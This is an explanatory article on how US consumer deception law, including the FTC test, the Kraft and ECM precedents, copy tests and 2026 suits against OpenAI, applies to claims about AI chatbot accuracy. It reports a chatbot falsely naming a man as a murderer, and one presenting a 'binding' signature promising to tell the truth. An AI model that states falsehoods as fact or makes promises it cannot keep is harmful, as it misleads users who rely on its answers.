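# What Users May Reasonably Expect of AI Answers Under Deception Law

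## What deception law asks, and how it applies to AI answers

Deception law forbids sellers to mislead consumers about what they sell. In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and every state also has its own consumer protection statute, often with similar wording. Most of these laws long predate chatbots but still apply to them. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the FTC again took the position that AI products and services are not exempt from Section 5, as summarised by the law firm Reed Smith (2026). It is harder to say how the test for deception applies to a product that will answer almost any question, often correctly but sometimes not.

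In *Craddock v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in San Francisco in July 2026, the owner of a bridal design business is suing OpenAI. The Daily Journal reported her allegations in *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026). She alleges that she bought a premium subscription in 2025 for help with strategy and documents, and that when she wanted to approach manufacturers, ChatGPT generated confidentiality agreements, which she sent out. She now calls the agreements "incomplete, inconsistent, or insufficiently qualified" and says she believed they protected her designs better than they did. She claims that OpenAI falsely represented ChatGPT as a capable business assistant that gives reliable advice and drafts usable documents. She says her expectation came from OpenAI's general presentation of ChatGPT as an assistant and from being charged for access.

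A complaint like Craddock's combines three separate questions: whether the agreements were defective, whether OpenAI's marketing was misleading, and whether OpenAI must pay for the harm a bad answer causes, regardless of its marketing.

A wrong answer is only weak evidence of misleading marketing. If a seller truthfully advertises a tool as right nine times in ten, a customer who gets a wrong answer has no deception claim. A customer who got only correct answers, however, may still have paid for the product because of a false accuracy figure. Liability for the answer itself comes mostly from other bodies of law, such as negligence, product liability and defamation, and it can arise even if the injured person never saw an advertisement. Lawyers tend to combine these claims in one suit. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a user in a California court, has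 six counts in product liability or negligence and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Robin Feldman, a law professor, told the Daily Journal in an interview about Craddock's suit that the liability question is whether AI models are more like libraries or more like active advisers. Courts can decide a deception claim without answering that question, because the claim depends on what the seller led people to expect.

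### The three elements

The standard American test comes from a letter that the FTC sent to Congress in October 1983, over the dissent of two commissioners. In this letter, the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the agency drew three elements out of decades of its own decisions:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer in question is one who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
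3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

Courts use nearly the same words. *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026) quotes them from *FTC v. Moses*, a 2019 federal appeals court decision.

A representation can be express, or it can be a claim that consumers infer. The FTC also treated the act of selling as a representation that the product is fit for the purposes for which it is sold. Those purposes are obvious for an air conditioner, but a general chatbot has no fixed purpose, so one has to look for them in the company's marketing. If the company shows its chatbot doing farm accounts and car repairs, those uses are among the purposes for which it is sold. The FTC wrote that omitting useful information is deceptive only when the missing fact was necessary to correct a belief that the marketing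 or the sale had reasonably created. A company therefore does not deceive anyone merely by publishing no error rate.

Who counts as a reasonable consumer depends on the audience. The FTC judges a claim aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and a claim aimed at the terminally ill by how an ordinary member of that group would take it. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. The FTC considers the advertisement's overall message, or net impression. The test does not cover puffery, which is vague praise that ordinary people do not take as fact.

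The FTC does not have to prove intent or identify a victim to establish deception. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, calls it well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to liability, and cites a 2005 federal appeals decision. Jindia and colleagues accept that the FTC need not show that a claim deceived any particular consumer, and the ANA (2025), the trade association of national advertisers, tells its members that the agency need not prove actual injury either. Their agreement carries some weight because Sayyed and Free Press both opposed large parts of the FTC's 2026 proposal, and advertisers have good reason to want a stricter test. The FTC could therefore bring a case about ChatGPT's business advice without a victim like Craddock, and a company could not defend itself by proving that its engineers sincerely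 believed the advertisement.

Intent still matters as evidence. If the seller meant to convey a certain meaning, the FTC presumes that consumers who took that meaning were reasonable. An internal memo about what a slogan should make people think can therefore seriously weaken the seller's defense.

### When a claim is material

The FTC treats injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept", reasoning that injury is likely if consumers would have chosen differently without the deception. It does not ask whether consumers had good reasons for their preferences.

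In several situations the agency presumes materiality, so that the seller has to produce evidence against it:

- The claim is express.
- The seller intended to make the implied claim.
- The seller knew, or should have known, that the claim was false or that an ordinary consumer would need the omitted information.
- The claim or omission significantly involves health, safety or a similar concern.
- The information goes to a central characteristic of the product, such as its purpose, efficacy or cost.

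Outside these situations, the FTC may need proof, such as a reliable survey, credible testimony, or a higher price for the product with the advertised feature.

Accuracy seems to be a central characteristic of a product meant to answer questions. Health claims can also be presumed material on a separate ground, because they concern health. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT advised a pastor to rest in a recliner, weeks before blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. It also alleges that OpenAI had told the public that the model had safeguards to recognise medical crises. If OpenAI did say this, few would dispute that it mattered to people asking about symptoms.

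The dispute is over implied claims that are less closely tied to performance. The FTC promised in 1983 to take "special caution" with implied claims that no presumption covers. Sayyed argues that the agency failed to do so in 2026, when it presumed that consumers across the industry care about undisclosed design objectives. Even Sayyed accepts the presumption for claims about performance, efficacy, health or safety, and most complaints about wrong answers concern such claims.

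Section 5 also covers the many people who use chatbots without paying, even though they make no purchase for a claim to influence. The FTC noted that material information may affect conduct other than buying, citing a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. Sending an unchecked contract to a manufacturer is similar conduct.

### Who can act, and what each must show

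**The FTC** has to prove the three elements. It can bring a case before its own administrative judge or, as Fair (2019) outlined, ask a federal court for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the Act. Most cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company without a ruling on the merits. The Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency cannot use Section 13(b) to get consumers their money back, so it has to use slower procedures. Individuals cannot sue under Section 5.

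**State attorneys general** enforce their own statutes. Florida's requires courts to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5, so the 1983 test matters in state court too. In its *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the Florida Attorney General's Office seeks an injunction under that statute. The ten counts also include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The fraud count is harder to prove than the statutory one because common-law fraud requires a knowing or reckless falsehood and someone who relied on it. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Florida moved for a temporary injunction on 28 September. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying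 ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that in October eight more states, including Iowa and Arizona, filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and that it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

Consumers sue under state law, and the requirements differ even among California's three statutes. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and "fraudulent" there means only that the public is likely to be deceived. The False Advertising Law covers statements that the seller knew, or should have known, were untrue or misleading. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act lists forbidden practices, such as claiming that a product has characteristics or uses it lacks. Courts apply the reasonable-consumer test under all three, but private plaintiffs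 must meet requirements that the FTC does not. They must have relied on the claim. Under the first two statutes, they must also have lost money or property because of it, which is hard for users of a free chatbot to show, and they can recover what they paid but not damages. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows damages, but only for people who bought for personal, family or household purposes, so someone who subscribed for a bridal business would probably not qualify.

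**Competitors** can sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Consumers cannot, because the plaintiff must show a likely injury to its own sales or reputation. Courts generally presume that a literally false statement deceives, but if the statement is true but misleading, the competitor usually needs a survey to show how buyers understood it.

**The National Advertising Division**, a self-regulatory body of the advertising industry, hears competitors' challenges to advertising claims and opens some cases itself. The advertiser must show that it has adequate support for the claim, so the challenger does not have to prove the claim false. The division can only recommend changes, but it may refer companies to the FTC if they refuse.

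### Why language models produce false statements

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as true. Fortune (2025) reported that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence.

Language models give false answers because of how they are built. A model learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Where thousands of documents agree on a fact, the likely continuation is also the true one. But when a fact appears once or never, as with most facts about private individuals, the model has no pattern to learn. It still produces a likely continuation, which looks like an answer, with a crime, a number of years or a place. Later training helps, but it can also reward guessing, because a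 test that gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know" favours a model that always answers. True and false answers are equally fluent, so the style gives a reader little warning.

Craddock alleges that she once questioned ChatGPT about its truthfulness from midnight to 5 a.m. and had it sign contracts promising to tell the truth. ChatGPT responded with what it presented as a binding electronic signature. ChatGPT generates such a promise by the same process of prediction that produced the confidentiality agreements, and the promise gives no assurance that the next answer will be true.

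Reliability also differs greatly from task to task, depending on how much good text exists on the subject and whether the facts have changed since training. Engineers can train a model intensively on problems with checkable answers, such as whether code runs, but much less easily on questions such as whether a contract clause will protect a small business. A model that can search the web or read an uploaded file can draw on that source, though it may misread it. In one complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office quotes OpenAI as advertising that ChatGPT's agent beats human performance "by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks. To contradict the marketing, the office cites an international study in which AI assistants, including ChatGPT, misrepresented news content about 45% of the time. Both claims can be correct because they concern different tasks and partly different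 products.

A single accuracy figure for a general chatbot therefore depends on whose questions are used to measure it. Suppose a model gets 99% of cooking questions right and 60% of questions about obscure points of law. A user who asks nine cooking questions for every legal one sees about 95% accuracy, while a user with the reverse mix sees about 64%. An advertiser who quotes the higher number to lawyers has misled them, even if the test was conducted honestly.

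### The order in which a tribunal works

A tribunal must know what a claim is before it can decide whether the claim is false. The FTC's policy on food advertising starts by identifying the claim, and so does its opinion against Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax. In that opinion, the FTC determined what the advertisements conveyed, then whether that was false or misleading, and then whether it was material. It considered the disclaimers inside an advertisement when determining the advertisement's message, and the disclaimers on the TurboTax website later, when deciding whether they cured a false impression.

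In a case like this, Craddock would first have to identify the words or images that presented ChatGPT as a reliable drafter of business documents. The word "assistant" alone may not be enough. The court would read them as an ordinary small-business owner would, if OpenAI was addressing such owners. Next, it would consider whether the claim was true, which depends on how well ChatGPT drafts such documents in general; her own agreements are one sample. A private plaintiff in California generally has to prove the claim false, but the FTC could instead challenge the company's substantiation, the evidence it held when it made the claim. The court would then ask whether any warning that AI makes mistakes reached her in a form that corrected the impression. Materiality would probably be easiest for her to prove, since someone who pays for help with contracts cares whether the contracts work.

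## How courts decide what an advertisement tells a reasonable consumer

Suppose a company runs a thirty-second video ad for its chatbot. A café owner photographs a lease and asks the chatbot whether she can safely sign it. The chatbot flags one clause and rewrites it, and she signs. A narrator calls the product "like an expert in your pocket", and the words "98% accurate" fill the screen above a notice in small type that AI can make mistakes. Nobody in the ad says that the owner can do without a lawyer, but a tribunal would have to decide whether the company still made that claim.

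### From the whole advertisement to a list of claims

The tribunal starts from the net impression of the whole film, so the signing scene counts as much as the narrator's words. In its 1983 statement, the FTC quoted a court's description of this approach as viewing "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". A company therefore gains little by showing that each sentence is true on its own. The FTC found that advertisements for the painkiller Anacin presented the drug's superiority as proven, although most of them never used the word "established", as the agency's complaint had.

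The next step is to identify the express claims, which is the easy part because the words themselves establish what the seller claimed. The only clear express claim in the café film is "98% accurate", and even that doesn't specify what the company measured.

To find implied claims, the FTC looks at the whole document, which phrases appear next to each other, and the nature of the claim and of the transaction. The label of Listerine, a mouthwash, carried the line "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line recommending it for bad breath, colds and sore throats. Neither line stated that killing germs prevents colds, but the FTC found that the two together implied it. Similarly, a viewer of the café film who sees a question, a correction and a signature in that order may well conclude that the correction made the lease safe to sign.

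An advertisement can also have more than one meaning. If reasonable consumers take a false meaning from it, the seller is liable for that meaning, even when the main message is accurate.

The tribunal then sets aside puffery. In a case against the drug company Pfizer, the FTC described puffery as the kind of claim for which neither the agency nor the consumer "would expect documentation". That is a useful practical test. Consumers wouldn't expect a company to have evidence for "the friendliest assistant around", but many would expect it for "finds errors in contracts". The surrounding claims can affect whether a phrase counts as puffery. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC accepted that people use the word "miracle" loosely. But the company had surrounded the phrase with grossly exaggerated claims, and the FTC thought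 that in that setting it would make consumers more likely to believe the antenna was better than others.

The FTC generally does not challenge claims about taste or appearance, or honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. But it generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because the common law allows consumers to rely on experts.

Finally, the tribunal considers whether the seller misled anyone by leaving something out. In one case from the mid-1970s, a dealer sold late-model used cars at close to list price without disclosing how previous users had treated them. The FTC reasoned that some buyers would take the price as a sign that nobody had used the car in a way that might seriously reduce its value, so the dealer's silence could mislead them. In *Leonard Porter*, another case from the same period, FTC staff argued that buyers of unmarked craft goods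 in Alaska would assume Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The FTC dismissed the complaint because the staff had not shown that buyers assumed this, and the commissioners could not tell from looking at the goods whether buyers would.

A complaint that a chatbot company does not disclose its error rate could resemble either case. If the company has advertised accuracy, the advertisement creates the expectation that the company's silence fails to correct. If it has made no claim about accuracy, someone has to prove what users assume, probably with surveys of AI users. *Leonard Porter* suggests that a tribunal should not guess.

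### When a tribunal may rely on its own reading

The leading case on implied claims concerns advertisements for Kraft Singles, a brand of cheese slices. In the early 1980s Kraft was losing customers to cheaper imitation slices, and it responded with a campaign about the milk in Singles. In one television commercial, a mother admits that she thought of skimping on her daughter. "Imitation slices use hardly any milk. But Kraft has five ounces per slice," she explains, and adds that the girl's bones therefore get the calcium they need. Meanwhile, milk fills a glass to a five-ounce mark.

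Kraft did use five ounces of milk for each slice. But processing removed about 30% of the calcium, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much as Kraft's. The FTC found that the commercial falsely implied both that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and that it had more than most imitation slices.

The commissioners reached both findings by studying the commercial itself. For the first claim they relied on the word "has", the repeated "five ounces", the word "so" that joined the milk to the calcium, and the picture of the glass. For the second they relied on the spoken comparison and a shot of a glass with very little milk. The administrative judge had also found both claims in another set of Kraft commercials, which showed children posing for a class photograph. The commissioners upheld the first finding there but rejected the second, because these commercials never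 compared Kraft with imitation slices and the outside evidence did not support the judge's reading.

Kraft argued on appeal that the FTC should need outside evidence for every implied claim. It said such a claim is by definition not plain from the advertisement, and five commissioners cannot know how shoppers with different backgrounds will read it. It also said the commissioners read the complaint first, so they know which hidden message to look for. Kraft added that advertisers who could not predict the FTC's reading would replace informative comparisons with vague "feel good" advertisements.

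In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against Kraft. Judge Flaum wrote that implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible. The FTC may rely on its own reasoned analysis when a claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement", but it may not go on a "fishing expedition" for barely discernible ones. Flaum conceded that Kraft had a good policy point. He thought legal scholars had made a "compelling argument" for normally using outside evidence, and he advised the FTC to settle on a consistent view of survey methods.

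The procedure comes from *Thompson Medical*, a 1984 FTC decision that Flaum followed. The commissioners first look at the advertisement itself. If they can't tell with confidence what it conveys, they turn to outside evidence, such as expert opinion or consumer testimony. The most convincing evidence is a survey of what people thought when they read the advertisement. In competitors' suits under the Lanham Act, judges generally want outside evidence of implied claims from the start. Flaum attributed this difference to the FTC's greater experience with deceptive advertising.

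The café film conveys fairly clearly that the chatbot can usefully check a lease, because it shows the chatbot doing so. At most, it would only faintly imply that the chatbot never errs. The claim that an owner can safely sign without a lawyer is somewhere between the two, and a careful tribunal would probably want a survey of how consumers understand the film.

Sayyed argues that the FTC ignored this distinction in its 2026 proposal when it collected slogans from several AI companies and drew a single implied claim from all of them. He would require copy tests, surveys or consumer testimony for each company and each representation. Kraft's case gives him considerable support. The commissioners in that case could point to particular words and pictures, and they refused to assume that a claim they found in one set of Kraft's commercials was also made in another.

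### How a copy test works

In a copy test, researchers recruit people who resemble the advertisement's audience and randomly assign them to two groups. The test group watches the original café film. The control group watches a version without the challenged part, in this case the scene in which the owner signs. Both groups then answer the same questions, usually beginning with open ones about what the film communicated, to avoid suggesting an answer.

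Say that 45% of the test group answer that the chatbot checks leases reliably enough to sign without a lawyer. This figure is too high as a measure of what the scene did, because 20% of the control group give the same answer without having seen the scene. Some of them are guessing, some agree with whatever a question suggests, and some already believed it. The researchers subtract the second figure from the first:

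45% − 20% = 25 percentage points

Those 25 points are the estimated effect of the signing scene. The subtraction is particularly important for AI, since many viewers have used a chatbot and already have firm ideas about how good it is.

The size of the groups matters as well. With *n* people in each group, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √[(0.45 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.80) / *n*]

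With 200 people in each group, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the true effect is plausibly between 16 and 34 points. With 50 in each group, the margin is about 18 points and the range is 7 to 43. A tribunal could conclude from the smaller test that the scene had some effect, but hardly that it misled a significant share of viewers.

Lawyers can also attack the choice of control. If the control film keeps the slogan about the expert, and that slogan conveys much the same message as the signing scene, more of the control group will give the challenged answer. The net figure then shrinks, although the original film is just as misleading. Badly designed questions can also make a survey unreliable. Kraft offered a survey to show that the comparison with imitation slices did not matter to buyers, but the FTC criticised the survey for giving respondents too few possible answers.

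The ECM BioFilms case shows how courts treat such evidence. ECM sold an additive that was supposed to make plastic biodegrade faster, and gave manufacturers a "biodegradable" logo to put on bags, bottles and containers. The FTC found that the word, used without qualification, implied complete decomposition in a landfill within five years. ECM denied that the word conveyed this claim, but did not dispute that the claim would be false if ECM had made it.

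Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale who ran the FTC's survey, asked each online respondent one of 60 questions and collected nearly 29,000 answers. Without the label, 13% of respondents thought a plastic bottle would fully decompose within five years, compared with at least 44% with it. The share rose from 16% to 44% for a plastic food container and from 21% to 41% for a plastic bag. The administrative judge doubted Frederick's method and rejected the implied claim. The full Commission reversed him, with one commissioner dissenting in part.

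ECM's own expert, David Stewart, telephoned 400 people and asked how long something biodegradable would take to decompose. Of those who answered with a number and a unit of time, 64% said five years or less, which was 23% of everyone he called. Writing for a federal appeals court in *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Stranch (2017) upheld the FTC's finding and held that Stewart's survey would have been enough to support it even if Frederick's had been flawed. Stewart's survey measured what people take the word "biodegradable" to mean and had no comparison group, so his 23% can't be compared directly with Frederick's net figures.

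ECM also argued that the people in this minority were unreasonable, because nothing biodegrades within five years and scientists do not use the word that way. Stranch answered that the public's impression counts, whether or not it is scientifically sound. She cited *Thompson Medical* for the point that popular and scientific meanings sometimes differ. AI companies also use many words whose technical and popular meanings differ. An engineer may use "accuracy" to mean the share of correct answers on one named test, while a customer may take it to mean how often the product will be right for him.

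### How many people must take the false meaning

The FTC has never set a percentage for the "significant minority" who must take the false meaning. Stranch collected the figures earlier tribunals accepted. In a case against the tyre maker Firestone, her own court had declined to overturn a finding of deception where the advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public. In *Telebrands*, in 2005, the FTC held that 10.5% to 17.3% was enough. Frederick's net figures in ECM's case ranged from 20 to 36 percentage points.

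The 25 points in the hypothetical copy test would be enough by these standards, and a company could lose even though 55% of the people who watched its film had not taken the false meaning from it. But all of these cases began with the FTC, and the appeals courts asked only whether substantial evidence supported the agency's conclusion, a standard that is easy to meet. A consumer who sues cannot count on the same deference, so it would be rash to treat 10% as a general threshold.

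### Who the reasonable consumer is

The reasonable consumer need not be clever or well informed, but the law does not protect every misunderstanding. In the FTC's example, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker can use the name without deceiving anyone in the legal sense.

Under the test California courts use, the plaintiff must show that "a significant portion of the general consuming public or of targeted consumers" could be misled while acting reasonably. A mere possibility that a few people might misunderstand is not enough. Like the FTC's phrase, the test sets no percentage.

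The words "targeted consumers" matter for AI because companies sell similar models to different kinds of people. A doctor who reads that a diagnostic tool has "95% sensitivity" knows that it correctly identifies 95% of sick patients. A patient may think that 95% of the tool's diagnoses are right, but that share could be far lower when the disease is rare. The same sentence can therefore be accurate in a medical journal and misleading in a consumer app. However, expertise in one field does not carry over to another. Lawyers know how to check a citation, but most have no special knowledge of how a language model produces one, and a tribunal should not assume that they do.

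The standard is stricter for advertisements aimed at children. In a case against a toy company, the FTC adopted the view that children are "unqualified by age or experience" to expect that advertisers exaggerate. An adult would easily recognize "knows everything" as puffery, but the phrase may be a factual claim in an advertisement for a homework app for nine-year-olds.

#### Why California courts rarely dismiss, and why Bodenburg lost

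On a motion to dismiss, the court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether her claim is plausible. Whether people would be deceived is usually a question of fact, and at that stage the court has no survey or testimony to answer it. In *Bodenburg v. Apple Inc* (2025), Judge Milan Smith of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, repeated his court's view that it is "rare" to dismiss a case on the ground that consumers would not be deceived. In November 2026, a magistrate judge in the Northern District of California applied the same test in *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*, a suit over how Anthropic advertised its chatbot subscriptions, and refused to dismiss it on that ground.

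Lisa Bodenburg had 5 GB of free storage on iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and began paying $2.99 a month for a 200 GB plan. Apple's agreement described paid storage as "additional", so she expected 205 GB, but she got 200 GB in all. She sued for breach of contract and under three California consumer statutes. The trial judge dismissed all her claims without letting her amend the complaint.

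Smith upheld the dismissal on two main grounds. First, Apple had never promised 205 GB, or "an additional 200 GB", so her expectation rested only on a possible ambiguity in one word. Second, the plan descriptions resolved any ambiguity by giving the total storage for each plan. He accepted that some consumers might share her expectation, but he found it implausible that a significant portion would.

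He compared her with two earlier plaintiffs. One had complained that a quarter of her lip balm stayed stuck in the dispenser, although the label gave the correct weight. The other had argued that the name "Diet Dr Pepper" promised help with losing weight. Both had lost because the court thought a reasonable buyer would not have understood the packaging as they did.

Smith wrote in the opinion that Bodenburg had to show statements that were "unambiguously deceptive to an ordinary consumer". Read literally, this would make ambiguous advertisements safe, which could hurt consumers. The FTC's rule is close to the opposite, since it holds a seller liable for any reasonable meaning that is false. Smith's requirement is probably narrower than it looks. He took the phrase from *Whiteside v. Kimberly Clark*, a 2024 case that the consumers won on appeal, in which the front of a packet of baby wipes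 said "Plant-based" and the back disclosed synthetic ingredients. He distinguished that case partly because Apple had made no deceptive statement that needed correcting.

The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in April 2026, in a suit over a water filter that cost about $15. Barnes & Thornburg's *Ninth Circuit Confirms Unreasonable Consumer Expectations Doom Omissions Claims* says the filter reduced the contaminants named in its advertising and carried a code linking to detailed performance data. The buyer complained about what the company had omitted. The law firm reads the decision as confirming that judges can and should apply the reasonable-consumer test at the start of a case.

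A person who sues over a chatbot would therefore do well to start with the company's most specific words. Someone who expected sound legal advice only because the company used the word "assistant" is in a position like Bodenburg's, because the expectation rests on one vague word. Someone who saw the café film is in a stronger position, because the company showed the product doing what she relied on it to do. She would still have to address any explanations on the company's website. In Bodenburg's case, the trial court considered Apple's web pages about its plans even though Bodenburg had not included them in her complaint.

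### Four claims about AI

A recent dispute between the online retailers Shein and Temu illustrates how judges separate puffery from fact. Shein accused Temu of instructing paid influencers to describe Temu's clothes as "cheaper and way better quality". Temu replied that this was puffery, but in January 2026 a federal judge in Washington declined to dismiss the false advertising claim. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet explains the reasons in *Temu's "cheaper and way better quality than Shein" claims were potentially falsifiable* (2026). The captions named a competitor and a specific characteristic that clothes buyers care about. They paired the vaguer claim about quality with a claim about price that anyone could check. They also came from people who appeared to have tried the clothes, so a reasonable consumer could think that somebody had made the comparison. The judge distinguished the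 captions from general boasts such as "better customer service". Tushnet is sympathetic to the ruling but notes that not every court would agree. The suit was between competitors under the Lanham Act, and the judge ruled before hearing any evidence, but the same considerations help in assessing claims about AI.

"Like an expert in your pocket" is the vaguest of the four claims considered here. The FTC quoted it in its 2026 proposal, along with "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion". Sayyed considers all three slogans aspirational language that nobody could prove false. The expert slogan is a simile that names no field of expertise, task or standard of performance, so it is hard to say what evidence would refute it.

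However, people want expertise from a product that answers questions. Laypeople can accept an expert's word without checking it, which is why the FTC treats expert opinions as statements of fact. A company that tells customers they are carrying an expert arguably invites the same trust. This argument stretches the FTC's rule, which covers opinions that experts give, not comparisons with experts. The slogan is probably puffery when it appears alone on a poster. In the café film, it accompanies a legal task and a signature, so it could contribute to a misleading impression, as "electronic miracle" did for the antenna.

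"Ph.D. level" is harder to classify. A doctorate is a real qualification with formal requirements, so the phrase compares the product with an identifiable group of people, and developers do test their models on graduate-level questions. As with the clothes, a buyer could reasonably suppose that someone had made the comparison and that the model had done as well as the people. But a company could argue that a doctorate certifies original research in one narrow field and implies no particular rate of correct answers, since people with doctorates are often wrong, especially outside their subject. On this view, ordinary people take "Ph.D. level" as a compliment, like "world-class".

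The phrase seems to make a factual claim, but it is unclear which one. The developer may mean a score on a science examination, while a user may understand that answers on any subject will be as dependable as a specialist's. The narrow meaning is plausible if most of the audience are working scientists. For the general public, the ECM decision suggests that the popular meaning would govern, and a copy test would be the best way to find out what that is. A tribunal might not need a copy test if the company printed the phrase above a chart of examination scores.

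"Replaces a lawyer" is much closer to an ordinary factual claim. It can be understood to mean that the product does the work for which someone like the café owner would otherwise pay a lawyer. The best argument for puffery, that everyone knows software has no licence and cannot appear in court, rules out only a more literal meaning. Anyone can test the claim about the work by giving the same leases to the product and to several lawyers, then having other lawyers grade the results without knowing whose they are. Sayyed, who is generous about puffery elsewhere, treats a claim that an AI system replaces a lawyer as express and falsifiable.

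The company could still dispute the scope of the claim by saying that it meant only simple documents. But if reasonable customers understood more than that, the FTC would hold it to the wider meaning as well. Craddock, the bridal designer suing OpenAI, has a harder task because she relies on OpenAI's general presentation of ChatGPT as an assistant. Florida's suit against OpenAI, by contrast, quotes a specific claim that its agent outperforms humans.

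A tribunal would almost certainly treat "98% accurate" as an express factual claim, not puffery. Consumers know that a company has to count something to arrive at 98%, and they would expect it to have documentation. A precise number also looks more credible than an adjective, which is presumably why companies advertise one. The best argument for puffery, though weak, is that a percentage without a named test or task has no definite meaning, so a sensible reader treats it as decoration, like "110% committed".

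The dispute would then move to what the number covers. If the chatbot scored 98% on a published test but does worse on leases, the company is in much the same position as Kraft. Kraft did use five ounces of milk in each slice, but its commercial misled people about how much of the milk's calcium they would get. Similarly, an advertisement that shows "98%" over a picture of a lease suggests that the number applies to leases. Under the Kraft decision, the FTC could probably find that claim from the advertisement itself.

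The FTC is also unlikely to pursue some actionable claims. In its 1983 statement, the agency said it would look closely before filing a complaint about a product that is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, since a seller who depends on repeat customers has little reason to mislead them. Sayyed thinks this applies to many general AI services, which cost little and are constantly compared in public, though he recognises that some answers are harder to evaluate than others. That difference matters to the café owner, who can judge within seconds whether a chatbot has written a good menu but may not learn for years whether it interpreted her lease correctly.

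### The Delaware decision on AI capability claims

In April 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many of the most important American business disputes, ruled on claims about AI that a company's founders had made to an investor. Bloomberg Law's May analysis, *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), took the ruling as a sign that Delaware courts will not treat inflated AI claims as "mere puffery in all corporate contexts". "AI washing" means exaggerating what a company's AI can do, or claiming that the company has AI when it doesn't.

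The siblings Itshak and Keren-Or On founded Movado PT Technologies to develop a phone app for people with muscle and joint problems. In June 2020 they sent the investor Kevin Kulak a presentation describing a "fully autonomous exercise coach" and an app that "is visually monitoring the user" to count repetitions and check posture. Kulak lent the company $250,000 later that year. Keren-Or On admitted under questioning that there had been no working product at the time, and called the autonomous platform a "vision".

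In *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al* (2026), the founders argued that Kulak was complaining about "speculation, hindsight, and forward-looking statements". Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick rejected this because the presentation described the app's abilities in the present tense and didn't warn that the technology was unfinished. She gave Kulak judgment on his fraud claim without a trial, but left a separate claim that the founders had breached their duties to shareholders for later proceedings.

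Kulak had to prove more than the FTC would under deception law. Delaware's fraud test required him to show that a false representation was made knowingly or with reckless indifference to the truth, and with the aim of getting him to act. He also had to show that he justifiably relied on it and lost money as a result. Itshak On's defence that he was "not a technical person" was therefore relevant, although it would not have been under Section 5. The defence failed because McCormick thought a company president should know whether the technology works before asking investors for millions.

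The decision helps consumers in one way, by treating "the app monitors your posture" as a statement of present fact, so the company cannot later say that it was describing an ambition. The same reasoning could reach a chatbot company that advertises a feature it has not finished building. But the founders had lost their lawyers two years earlier and offered no evidence against Kulak's account of his reliance, so a well-funded company would test the defence more severely than this case did. Movado's app also could not do what the presentation described, so McCormick did not have to decide how reliable a product must be before its maker can say that it works. That question matters for chatbots because most complaints about them concern products that perform the advertised task, but less reliably than the customer expected.

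## What users believe about AI answers, and how often the answers are wrong

To find that a chatbot is less reliable than its customers expected, a court needs evidence of what they expected and of how the chatbot performs. Researchers have published a good deal of both, but they have seldom measured the two for the same task and model, and few had advertising in mind. A court would have to work out what each number measures before using it.

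### What people say about using and trusting chatbots

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. In the survey, 49% said they use chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, when Pew asked a slightly different question. Among all adults, 42% search for information with a chatbot and 20% get medical advice from one. More, 60%, read the AI summaries that appear above search results, so many people get AI answers without opening a chatbot.

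These figures measure use, and people can use chatbots without fully trusting them. Pew came closer to measuring trust when it asked whether chatbots help or hurt how informed people are: 28% of adults said they help and 5% said they hurt. Since only 49% of adults use chatbots, that 28% is about 57% of users. But someone can feel better informed by a source that is sometimes wrong. About six in ten adults also lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but they may still trust a particular answer about a lease.

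The same difficulty arises with health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of another 3,488 adults, surveyed by Pew in June 2026, use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of adults use them to diagnose symptoms. Among the health users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. These ratings do not prove that patients expect accurate answers, because speed and low cost were among the most common reasons people gave for using chatbots. Earlier Pew research cited in the paper found that people who get health information from chatbots were more likely to call it convenient than accurate.

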